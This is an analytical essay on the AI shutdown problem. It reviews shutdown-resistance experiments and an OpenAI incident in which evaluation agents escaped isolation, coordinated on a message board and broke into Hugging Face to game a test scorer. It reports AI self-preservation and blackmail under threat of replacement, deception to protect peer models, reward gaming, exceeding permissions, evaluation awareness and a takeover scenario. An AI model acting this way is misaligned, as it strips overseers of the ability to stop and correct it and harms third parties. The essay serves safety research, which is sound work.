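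In an experiment that Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every available key before opening the last chest. It had learned to value keys for their own sake. An AI that trained a successor could not be sure that the successor would learn the intended goal. Making exact copies of itself would not necessarily be safe for the AI either. If it wants to maximise the amount of metal that it bends itself, each copy will be a rival that wants to bend the metal instead.

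Salib's prediction depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Recognising the risk seems easiest, since most people can follow the argument, while few can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. So an AI would probably see the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it knew how to control the result. Salib expected progress to level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

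Events since then give this prediction little support. AI systems have taken over a growing share of AI research at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and progress has not levelled off. Salib could reply that these systems may not have lasting goals for a successor to threaten, or that people are the ones deciding to improve them. The 2024 paper excluded systems with no basic model of their own goals. It also warned that people might push ahead anyway, including by running millions of human-level copies that work together, which is very close to the loop developers are now building.

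Even if Salib is right, an AI's fear of its successors would do little to help people keep control. Developers usually stop running a model once they have a better one, so an AI that fears replacement also has a reason to resist its developers. Salib suggests that several such AIs might cooperate to obstruct human research. This would slow the explosion, but the creators would lose authority over the AIs.

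Salib's argument is also hard to combine with Thorstad's. Salib accepts instrumental convergence and assumes an AI that strongly protects its goals. Thorstad's AI may care enough about people to accept shutdown, and it might accept a better successor for the same reason. Someone who finds both arguments reassuring has to assume that an AI would protect its goals when considering a successor but give them up when people ask it to stop.

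### Rewarding an agent for shutting down

A simple way to make an agent accept shutdown is to reward it for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that the size of the reward matters. Suppose normal operation is worth 100 to an agent and there is a 50 per cent chance that people will press the button. By interfering, the agent can lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. Interfering uses up resources, so an agent that interferes and keeps running gets only 95.

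| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the pressing | Cause the pressing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 93.5 | 81.5 | Prevent |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 | Leave alone |
| 110 | 105 | 96.5 | 108.5 | Cause |

The agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 88.75 and 101.25. If the agent lost 1 instead of 5 by interfering, the range would shrink to 97.75 to 100.25. The reward therefore has to match what the agent expects to gain by carrying on, which may change whenever the agent becomes more capable. Even if the two matched perfectly, the agent would be indifferent to the button and have no reason to repair it if it broke.

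### Agents with no preference over how long they run

Thornley has proposed avoiding the problem by giving an agent no preference between runs of different lengths, which differs from valuing them equally. If an agent values a short run and a long run equally, discovering one more fact in the long run makes it prefer the long one. An agent with no preference between them may still have none after that small improvement. Its preferences are incomplete, so Thornley's second theorem does not apply.

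The forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains why some such gap is necessary. People want a running agent to put effort into turning a poor result into a good one, but none into causing or preventing its own shutdown. If it valued each result exactly as much as being shut down, it would have to value the two results equally, and it would stop trying to do better.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tested the idea in 2026 with small agents that collected coins on a grid. As Thorstad describes it, each agent could press a button to make its run longer. The researchers trained it to choose at random between the possible lengths and to collect as many coins as it could in a run of that length. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

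The drawback is that a neutral agent may end its run when continuing would be much better. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or two in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run and gets two coins, while a neutral agent chooses each run half the time and averages 1.5. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still choose it only half the time and would average 50.5. The neutral agent would get the maximum score in both cases on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because the measure compares the coins an agent collects only with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. They acknowledge that this differs from ordinary usefulness.

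Thorstad calls this a high safety tax and doubts that developers should accept it without better evidence that resistance is a serious danger. The tax would be small if people decided how long the agent ran, since they could leave a useful agent switched on. It would be larger for an agent that has to keep itself running, for example by recharging its own battery.

An agent with incomplete preferences might also find an indirect reason to interfere with shutdowns. Suppose its run ends in a poor result 40 per cent of the time, a good result 20 per cent of the time and a shutdown 40 per cent of the time. It could arrange to be shut down in half the cases that would have gone poorly, and prevent an equal number of shutdowns in cases that would then go well. Good results would rise to 40 per cent and poor results would fall to 20 per cent. Shutdowns would still happen 40 per cent of the time,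 but people would no longer control when they happened.

A comment below the post defends the design by adding a rule that compares two plans separately for each possible shutdown time. Suppose an agent that leaves the button alone would score 1 if it shut down at the second step and 3 if it shut down at the third, while one that spent its first step blocking the button would score 0 and 2 at those times. Leaving the button alone scores higher at either time, so the rule forbids blocking it, even though blocking makes the later shutdown more likely. This works as long as interference lowers the agent's score. If a system found a way to delay its shutdown that also helped with its work, the rule would not necessarily forbid it.

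### Agents that want to shut themselves down

The opposite design makes being shut down the AI's main goal and useful work its secondary goal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this proposal, which the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson also discussed. The developers make shutdown just difficult enough that a safe AI cannot achieve it, so it does the useful work instead. If the AI becomes dangerously capable, it can overcome that difficulty and shuts itself down.

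Conitzer suggests placing the AI inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, and a shutdown button lies just outside it. The outer one is as strong as the developers can make it. Every ability that would worry the developers should also give the AI an easy way to reach the button. For example, if they fear the AI might gain unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a public web page that triggers the shutdown as soon as the AI visits it, and tell the AI about the page.

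For a developer worried about self-improvement, the attraction is that the system would stop without anyone having to notice the danger or agree to act. But Conitzer's informal proof that the arrangement is safe needs four strong assumptions:

- Any dangerous set of abilities includes a weaker set that is already enough to reach the button.
- Developers test an AI between these two levels before they try a stronger one.
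- That AI shuts itself down immediately, without doing anything else first.
- The developers then stop building stronger AI.

The assumption about testing may not hold if progress is rapid. If each new model is far more capable than the last, developers may go straight from a model that cannot reach the button to one that is dangerous in ways they did not foresee.

The AI might also pursue its main goal in a harmful way. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent with too large a reward for shutting down might deliberately cause harm to make people press the button. Conitzer's easily reached button is meant to remove that incentive, but an AI might still delay its shutdown to make sure it was permanent, or create other AI systems to keep it shut down. It could also waste time looking for a way to shut down instead of working. If people had come to depend on it, its eventual shutdown could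 seriously harm them.

The developers' promise to stop may be the hardest assumption to satisfy. When the AI shuts itself down, they lose a valuable system even though no disaster has happened. They could restart it with a stronger inner sandbox, and strengthen the sandbox again each time it escaped, until the AI was dangerous and could no longer reach the button.

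## Shutdown tests on language models

Thornley's theorems apply to agents that satisfy certain assumptions, and nobody knows how closely a real language model satisfies them. Researchers have therefore tested models more directly, by telling a model in a controlled setting that it is about to be shut down and counting how often it lets that happen.

A model that carries on after such a notice might have a drive to survive, might just be persisting at its task, or might be confused about which of two conflicting instructions to follow, so the counts need interpreting. A drive to survive would be the most worrying explanation, because it could lead the model to resist any order to stop. Persistence would be a problem mainly when the order came in the middle of a task, and better instructions should resolve confusion.

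### Interrupting a maths test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive test so far. They gave thirteen leading models maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, they told the model that its next request would trigger a shutdown. They counted it as resisting if it still answered more problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

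At this stage, nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. The models had been told to solve the problems and notified that something was about to stop them. Thorstad therefore finds the result unsurprising. It shows that the models would get around an obstacle to their work, but not that they would disobey the people in charge.

The researchers then told the models to comply. Resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but Grok 4 needed much stronger wording.

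| What the instructions said about shutdown | Runs in which Grok 4 resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Between 88% and 95% |
| Comply with it | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the current task | 67% |
| It takes priority over literally any other instruction | 2% |

The shutdown was the same in every row, but resistance nearly vanished in the last row, where one sentence ranked the instructions differently. That change should not have nearly eliminated a strong drive to survive, so the result suggests that Grok 4 resisted because its task conflicted with the order to stop. The middle rows are still alarming in practice. An engineer who wrote "comply even if it interferes with your task" would reasonably expect Grok 4 to comply, but it failed to do so two times in three.

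### Telling models how to comply

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that unclear instructions explained most of the resistance. They built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To comply, Gemini had to request the next problem immediately, which triggered the shutdown. They counted anything else as a failure, even harmless reactions such as submitting its answers early. Their failure rates are therefore not comparable with those of Schlatter and colleagues, who counted only successful resistance.

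With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs. Telling it in advance to allow a shutdown raised this to 84 per cent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the reasoning that Gemini wrote before acting. In the runs where it failed to comply, it usually reasoned that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. Sometimes it did nothing, reasoning that this was how to accept a shutdown.

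They rewrote the instructions to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else and that the model should comply by continuing to request problems. Gemini then complied every time. The same wording eliminated resistance in o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

Two more versions tested directly for a drive to survive. In one, the researchers kept the clear instructions but added that the model would be wiped and replaced with a newer one. In the other, they returned to the original instructions but shut the model down only after it had submitted its answers, so complying would end its operation without keeping it from finishing the task. All three models complied in every run of both versions.

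A model with a perfect score could still fail on rare occasions. If it never fails in 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 500 runs, the limit is about 0.6 per cent. At those rates, if a company ordered 10,000 copies to stop, 30 to 60 of them could keep running. Its engineers could still stop those copies from outside, and none of these experiments included an attempt to prevent that.

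Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not present their wording as a general solution. They also tested the clarified instructions written by Schlatter and colleagues, which worked less well than their own even though both were meant to say much the same thing.

### Blackmail under threat of replacement

The best evidence for something like a drive to survive comes from experiments by Lynch and colleagues for Anthropic. In the version Thorstad describes, Claude 4 could infer from a fictional company's emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

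Unlike the maths tests, this experiment examined whether Claude would harm somebody to prevent a shutdown it had found out about, and in some runs it did. Nobody had asked Claude to shut down, so it was not disobeying an order.

Lynch and colleagues tested whether Claude resorted to blackmail to finish work that its replacement would abandon. They gave the models no explicit goal and said the replacement would have the same priorities, but most of the models they tested still resorted to blackmail. Explicit instructions against harmful conduct did not eliminate the blackmail either.

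The models gave different explanations in their written reasoning. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be a mistake. Some distrusted the assurance about the new model's priorities, or thought that an executive who was having an affair could not be trusted. A few immediately cited the importance of preserving themselves. Lynch and colleagues suspected a combination of desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. The scenario was contrived, since it gave the model a secret to use and little time to do anything else.

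A 2026 study from two University of California campuses found that models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro used deception to prevent the shutdown of other AI models, although nobody had told them to (OECD AI incident monitor, *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders*, 2026). The researchers suggested that models might be imitating the way people protect one another, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026).

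Protecting another model is different from resisting one's own shutdown, and a drive to survive would not explain it. The result still matters for any plan that relies on AI to help stop a system. Anthropic already uses copies of Claude to monitor other copies, and a monitor with this tendency might not report a system if it predicted that people would switch that system off.

### Which explanation fits

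The table compares what each explanation predicts with what happened.

| Situation | Drive to survive | Persistence at a task | Confusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts a task, with no instruction to allow it | Resists | Resists | May resist | Three models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs |
| Clear instruction that shutdown comes first | Resists | Probably complies | Complies | 2% resistance in Grok 4, none in three other models |
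| The same instruction, and a newer model will replace it | Resists even more | Probably complies | Complies | No resistance in three models |
| Shutdown comes after the task | Resists | Complies | Complies | No resistance in three models |
| Threat of replacement, with no explicit goal | Resists | Complies | Complies | Most models still resorted to blackmail |

Persistence and confusion together explain the first four rows, but they are hard to separate. Gemini had information about both its task and the shutdown, but no rule for which mattered more. Neither explanation fits the last row well. A weak drive to survive that appears when there are no instructions, but that clear instructions can override, would fit all five rows. Several separate causes would fit them too, and these experiments can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

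Persistence is less sinister than a will to live, but it may be nearly as much of a problem for someone trying to interrupt self-improvement. The maths tests produced a small example of instrumental convergence, which does not require a will to live. A system in charge of building a better model would always be in the middle of a task when people tried to stop it.

The explanation matters more for the remedy. If resistance comes from the task, a developer can add a rule about shutdown to the standing instructions of every system it runs, with almost no effort. If it comes from a drive acquired in training, developers would have to detect the drive and then change the training.

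### From a maths test to a catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future models probably will too unless developers act to prevent it. But Thorstad denies that this is good evidence that future systems would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad gives four reasons, which all concern the study by Schlatter and colleagues.

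Nothing serious was at stake in the maths test, since no model would have caused significant harm by answering more problems. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about catastrophes from it, because a model might behave quite differently if people told it that lives depended on its stopping. But creators who interrupted self-improvement early would be acting on a suspicion, perhaps without giving a reason, and the maths test resembles that situation more closely.

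Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda weaken this objection a little, because they found the same basic behaviour in a test they built themselves. The blackmail experiment used an entirely different task, but it also measured something different. It seems fairly safe to say that models have sometimes avoided shutdown when nobody told them not to, but it is still unknown how far this extends beyond a few artificial settings.

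The third reason, that the problem lay mostly with Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually unsafe, holds only for the runs in which the researchers had told the models to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5, which were among the most capable models in the study, resisted about as often as Grok 4 did. Even one model in thirteen ignoring a plain instruction is not very comforting, because when several companies are racing, that model may be the one that has to stop.

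Finally, Thorstad points out that clearer instructions made the resistance disappear in the DeepMind experiment. This is probably the best of the four reasons, because it shows that a simple remedy worked. However, the three models in that experiment did not include Grok 4, which had resisted the most. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also found the right wording by reading about failures and trying again, and a developer facing a runaway system might not have a second attempt.

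Thorstad is right that these results do not show that AI systems would resist shutdown to the point of catastrophe. But the tests had trivial stakes and covered only a handful of models, so they are weak evidence either way and can't show that the systems would comply with shutdown.

### Results from the models of 2026

All the models in the maths tests are now old. Companies publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards, and the cards from late 2026 include several measures closely related to whether a model complies with shutdown.

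Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions. In each session, one AI model puts the new model into a simulated scenario and another scores its behaviour on several dozen scales, including one for unprompted self-preservation.

A score on this scale doesn't measure how often a model resists shutdown, because the audit scores nearly every session on every scale, even if the subject never comes up. Suppose scores run from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), and only 40 of 2,100 scenarios threaten a model with shutdown. A model that scored 10 in all 40 and 1 in the rest would average less than 1.2. Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing one model with another.

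Anthropic also monitored the copies of the model used by its own staff, and the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs checked. Anthropic found that, as in the maths tests, the model did this to complete a user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. In the audit, the model was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but slightly more likely than Claude Opus 5 to act without required human approval.

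OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger improvement. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and simulated how GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have continued them. A monitor looked for conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. It flagged 73 of Sol's responses (0.135 per cent) and 34 of Astra's (0.063 per cent).

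In a different test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, researchers gave models very difficult or impossible tasks to see if they would exceed their permissions. OpenAI said that Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time and that Astra never did. In a similar test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Astra took actions outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 simulations (12 per cent) when the instructions did not say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled this out.

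As with Grok 4, a clear prohibition removed nearly all of the bad behaviour. The results also show that a zero on one test is weak evidence of a zero on the next, even when the two tests are meant to measure nearly the same thing.

Rates of shutdown resistance have probably fallen, since newer models are generally better at staying within explicit limits, which is most of what the maths tests required. But this is an inference from related behaviour, because none of these measures repeats the 2025 experiments on a newer model. The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 may not show whether rates have fallen either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes section headings from the card that include impossible tasks, escapes from restricted environments and a test of whether the model protects its goals from change. None of these headings mentions shutdown, although the general audit could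 still include it.

### Models that recognise a test

Newer models are also more likely to notice that they are being tested. Anthropic used tools that inspect a model's internal workings and estimated that Mythos 5.2 recognised a test, and that this affected a real choice, in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

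It is unclear whether a model behaves better or worse when it suspects a test. It might behave better because it thinks somebody is grading it, in which case the tests make it look safer than it is, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found signs of the second effect in Gemini. When they gave it no instruction about shutdown, a third of the runs where it failed to comply included reasoning about whether the shutdown was part of the real puzzle. When they told it in advance to allow the shutdown, it failed much less often, but 89 per cent of the remaining failures included such reasoning.

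OpenAI tried to correct for the problem by excluding every simulated task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, so the improvement does not seem to depend on the tasks in which a model mentioned being tested. It could still depend on tasks in which a model recognised the test but did not mention it in its reasoning.

Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, was more pessimistic. References to being tested appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41 per cent of samples at high effort and 51 per cent at the highest effort. Because of these references and the short time available, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

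It may also become harder to work out why a model resists. The argument that confusion explains the resistance is based largely on what Gemini wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, and better at controlling what the reasoning contains. If Astra carried on working in a repeat of the maths test, researchers would have less reason to believe its explanation.

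### A system in the middle of improving itself

None of these experiments interrupted a system that was building its own successor. The closest is another simulation by the AI Security Institute, in which Astra helped with safety research at a fictional AI company. The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging the research unprompted. This is encouraging, but the simulation tested whether Astra would do the work honestly, and nobody ordered it to stop.

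A real halt would differ from the maths test in several ways that could matter. The system might have been working for weeks under instructions to go as fast as possible, which an order to stop would contradict. The maths test also involved only one copy of the model, with no helpers or training jobs that could keep running after it stopped. Anthropic lists very long sessions and situations with many agents among the blind spots of its audit, which imitates the latter by having one model play all the other agents.

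In the experiment where Gemini accepted being replaced by a newer model, it had no part in building that model and no reason to care how it turned out. A self-improving system would be replaced by something it had worked on, and stopping it would leave that work unfinished. Its involvement in the work could make it more or less cooperative, depending on what it had been trained to pursue.

The experiments also don't measure honest persuasion. A system could obey every order to stop and still prevent a halt by giving its creators good reasons not to order one. It would score perfectly on a test of obedience, and its reasons might even be correct.

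Finally, each result comes from testing one version of a model, and self-improvement produces new versions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limit of its analysis the possibility that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A developer can test each new model before letting it work on the next, but the tests take time. Apollo had three days with Astra. If AI shortened each round of improvement to ten days, even a three-day test would take up nearly a third of the round, and the developer would have to pause the loop until the test was done.

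## The Hugging Face break-in as a test of stopping in practice

None of these tests required a company to stop agents that were already out of control. OpenAI had to do that in July 2026, after agents it was evaluating went beyond their task and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were not building their own successors, so the incident does not show how fast a self-improvement loop would run. But OpenAI's staff had to notice the behaviour, decide to stop it and find everything that was running.

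OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives a detailed chronology. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did, mainly between 7 and 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

### From the first message to the halt

In June and July the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions, as other agents had already done during training. The times below are in UTC.

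| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a message asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI records no response |
| 26 May | Agents in training gained internet access that they were not supposed to have | Around this time, a team at OpenAI saw some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to an internal service | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
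| 4–7 July | Heavy use by the agents crashed the service | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nobody stopped them |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut them off |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
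| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, blocked the test and told the public |

OpenAI's agents misbehaved for about two months before the company stopped them. It did not learn that they had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended.

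### What the agents were after

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the July tests. METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. It also found that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

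The agents did all this to pass a test called ExploitGym. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of the tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to produce the required answers without doing the work, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

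In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. Its fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), mentions both the search for solutions and the worry about the scorer. It adds that OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

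The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but most joined in anyway. Of 533 agents already using the board, more than 90 per cent took part. OpenAI found a few that refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical", but their refusals did not stop the others.

### Why OpenAI noticed so late

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. They covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not applied them because it underestimated the model, according to 杨's Chinese news report *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. Monitoring everything also takes a lot of computing power, as OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much as the work being monitored.

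The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, so the extra day's warning that OpenAI expects from its current monitors would have left time to stop them. The estimate may be a little generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, and monitors running in July would have lacked that improvement.

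On 27 June the alarm worked, and responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym. They still let the test continue, so missing monitors can't explain this failure either. The mistake was understandable, because ExploitGym is a hacking test and an alert about hacking would have looked like part of it. A company testing a self-improving system could make the same mistake, because its researchers would be hoping for rapid improvement.

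On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' access and fixed the weaknesses it had found. But the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board, or did not understand its importance, although another team had seen activity on it in late May. They allowed the tests to restart on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight on 8 July. The halt achieved very little because OpenAI had repaired the service without understanding what the agents were doing.

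OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of these early signs. Neither the people who saw the first signs nor the people with authority to act had all the information. A more capable monitor might not have fixed that.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The final alert came from an ordinary security tool at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the security tool, and created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved the challenge that the test had set it.

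Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one group of these agents ran on a different internal model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. This model was from the same family as Astra. The group regained administrator access with help from material that earlier agents had left behind. Ending the earlier agents' runs had not undone their work, so a different model could pick it up days later. To halt a system that has been active for some time, a company may therefore have to remove what it left behind as well as switch it off.

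In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files only that day, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI stopped a lot more once it understood what had happened. It paused its most advanced models wherever they could run code in its research clusters or use tools that might reach the internet. By 23 July, staff reported that all work with the research model's family had ended, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the model that had led the attack, including work on models derived from it. It later encrypted the weights and removed copies from where researchers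 had used them.

On 29 July, OpenAI found one more version from the same family still running and shut it down. So it took nine days from the discovery of the agents' role in the break-in to switch off every known version of an experimental model that only a few employees had used. Vermeer called a local off switch trivial because someone only has to unplug a cable, but OpenAI first had to find every version that was still running.

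OpenAI also paused some aspects of its training. The title of *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) makes the pause sound broader, but the article explains its limits. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. It then resumed smaller runs but kept its largest planned run on hold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that the large run restarted on 28 August, so the hold lasted less than six weeks even if it began on 20 July.

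The break-in was one reason for the pause. Another was that OpenAI had found signs that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that no single event had been decisive and that nobody should take the pause as a sign of imminent disaster. It is therefore hard to know how long OpenAI would have waited if the agents' conduct had been its only concern.

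OpenAI resumed each kind of work as it met new security requirements, and gave priority to safety research. Models had to run in more isolated environments with stricter limits on what they could reach. OpenAI also began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

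OpenAI set these conditions itself and decided when it had met them. A committee of its foundation's board oversees its safety practices, but OpenAI has not described any outside body that had to approve the restart. The company had good reason to be careful, since another break-in would have been embarrassing. It also had commercial reasons to resume quickly, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

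Much of the company's work continued throughout. Customers could still use OpenAI's products, including GPT-5.6 Sol, even though some copies of Sol had joined the attack. OpenAI could reasonably defend this because giving models the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT cut their tendency to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than a hundred in some tests. Restrictions on Astra also left researchers free to move work to other models, as OpenAI's later figures on computing power showed, so the company slowed its self-improvement loop but did not interrupt it.

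Anthropic also paused. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that it stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. This is weak evidence against the fear that rivals will always carry on, because each company was reacting to its own problems and they had not agreed to pause together. OpenAI also expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

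### The thirty-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed what staff must do when an alarm goes off. Its monitoring system is meant to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and it pages them at any hour for the most serious alerts. If those paged cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

A test must now stop unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue, whereas in June it could continue unless somebody saw enough reason to stop it. If the rule had applied at 12:03 on 19 July, responders would have had to clear the alert or pause the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. The rule might have made less difference on 27 June, because staff could have explained the activity as part of a hacking test and wrongly dismissed the alert.

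The rule also relies on monitors being switched on and on people accepting unnecessary pauses. If most serious alerts are harmless, staff will be tempted to clear them too easily. OpenAI is building tools that would let responders stop evaluations across the company, and it wants tests to stop automatically if nobody answers an alert. It eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems, which would remove the human delay but make false alarms more disruptive.

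These are internal rules, and OpenAI could relax them. Even under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would depend largely on companies to notice and report incidents.

### Successfully contained or lucky

One reassuring part of the incident is that OpenAI's staff could stop the agents once they decided to. The models ran on the company's own servers, and OpenAI has not reported that any agent stole a model's weights or set up a copy elsewhere.

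The agents also showed little sign of resisting shutdown. They tried to get around technical restrictions and deceive an automated scorer, but METR found no case in which their stated reason was to deceive people. Some volunteered for experiments that crashed or ended their own runs because the results might help the others. An agent with a strong drive to survive would be unlikely to do that. But in a large group, it may not matter much whether each agent wants to survive, because an agent that accepts its own end can still help the others continue a project that people would want to stop.

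Luck played a large part as well. The attack peaked on 11 July. Around the start of 12 July, a large fraction of the agents' runs ended at the same time, including all the central coordinators that METR had identified. METR does not know why. Hugging Face then cut off the remaining access on 13 July, so the attack ended without OpenAI deciding to end it.

The agents' aims also limited the damage. They were trying to pass a test, not to stay undetected for long. On 19 July they had administrator access and credentials for a security tool, and nobody had stopped them for more than five hours. Agents with a more lasting aim might have used that time to make themselves much harder to remove, although the incident can't show whether they would have succeeded.

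Each interpretation is right about a different part of the check. OpenAI had the means to stop its agents, and they did not fight the shutdown. But the company noticed too late, and it chose to continue when it saw warning signs. It has acted more cautiously since then, including when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it learned to do so from an attack that had already succeeded.

### The dispute over "rogue" agents

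Cotra, one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, was much more pessimistic than OpenAI or the METR report. Six months earlier, researchers had documented single agents cheating by editing tests or looking up answers. To Cotra, the break-in felt more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover. Cotra thought another jump of that size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness might lead agents to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company.

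Cotra expected frontier agents to be capable of this within about six months, which would be early 2027. That prediction covered only the hidden group of copies. In Cotra's scenario, the takeover comes later, after the hidden agents have recruited newer and more capable models and weakened the systems meant to detect them. Meanwhile, people go on supplying computing power and handing over more of the company's work, so the creators would be helping with both the AI's recursive self-improvement and its resistance to being stopped. Cotra doubted that there would be another warning this clear, because future agents might hide better and companies might play down what they found.

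The scenario is coherent, but "halfway" is an impression on an undefined scale, and one very bad incident does not establish a trend. The July agents had also been trained to be unusually persistent and to work together. OpenAI's later tests are evidence against such a trend, since Astra stayed within its limits in a simulation based on the break-in. This is only modestly reassuring, because METR's investigators had not expected anything on this scale in July either.

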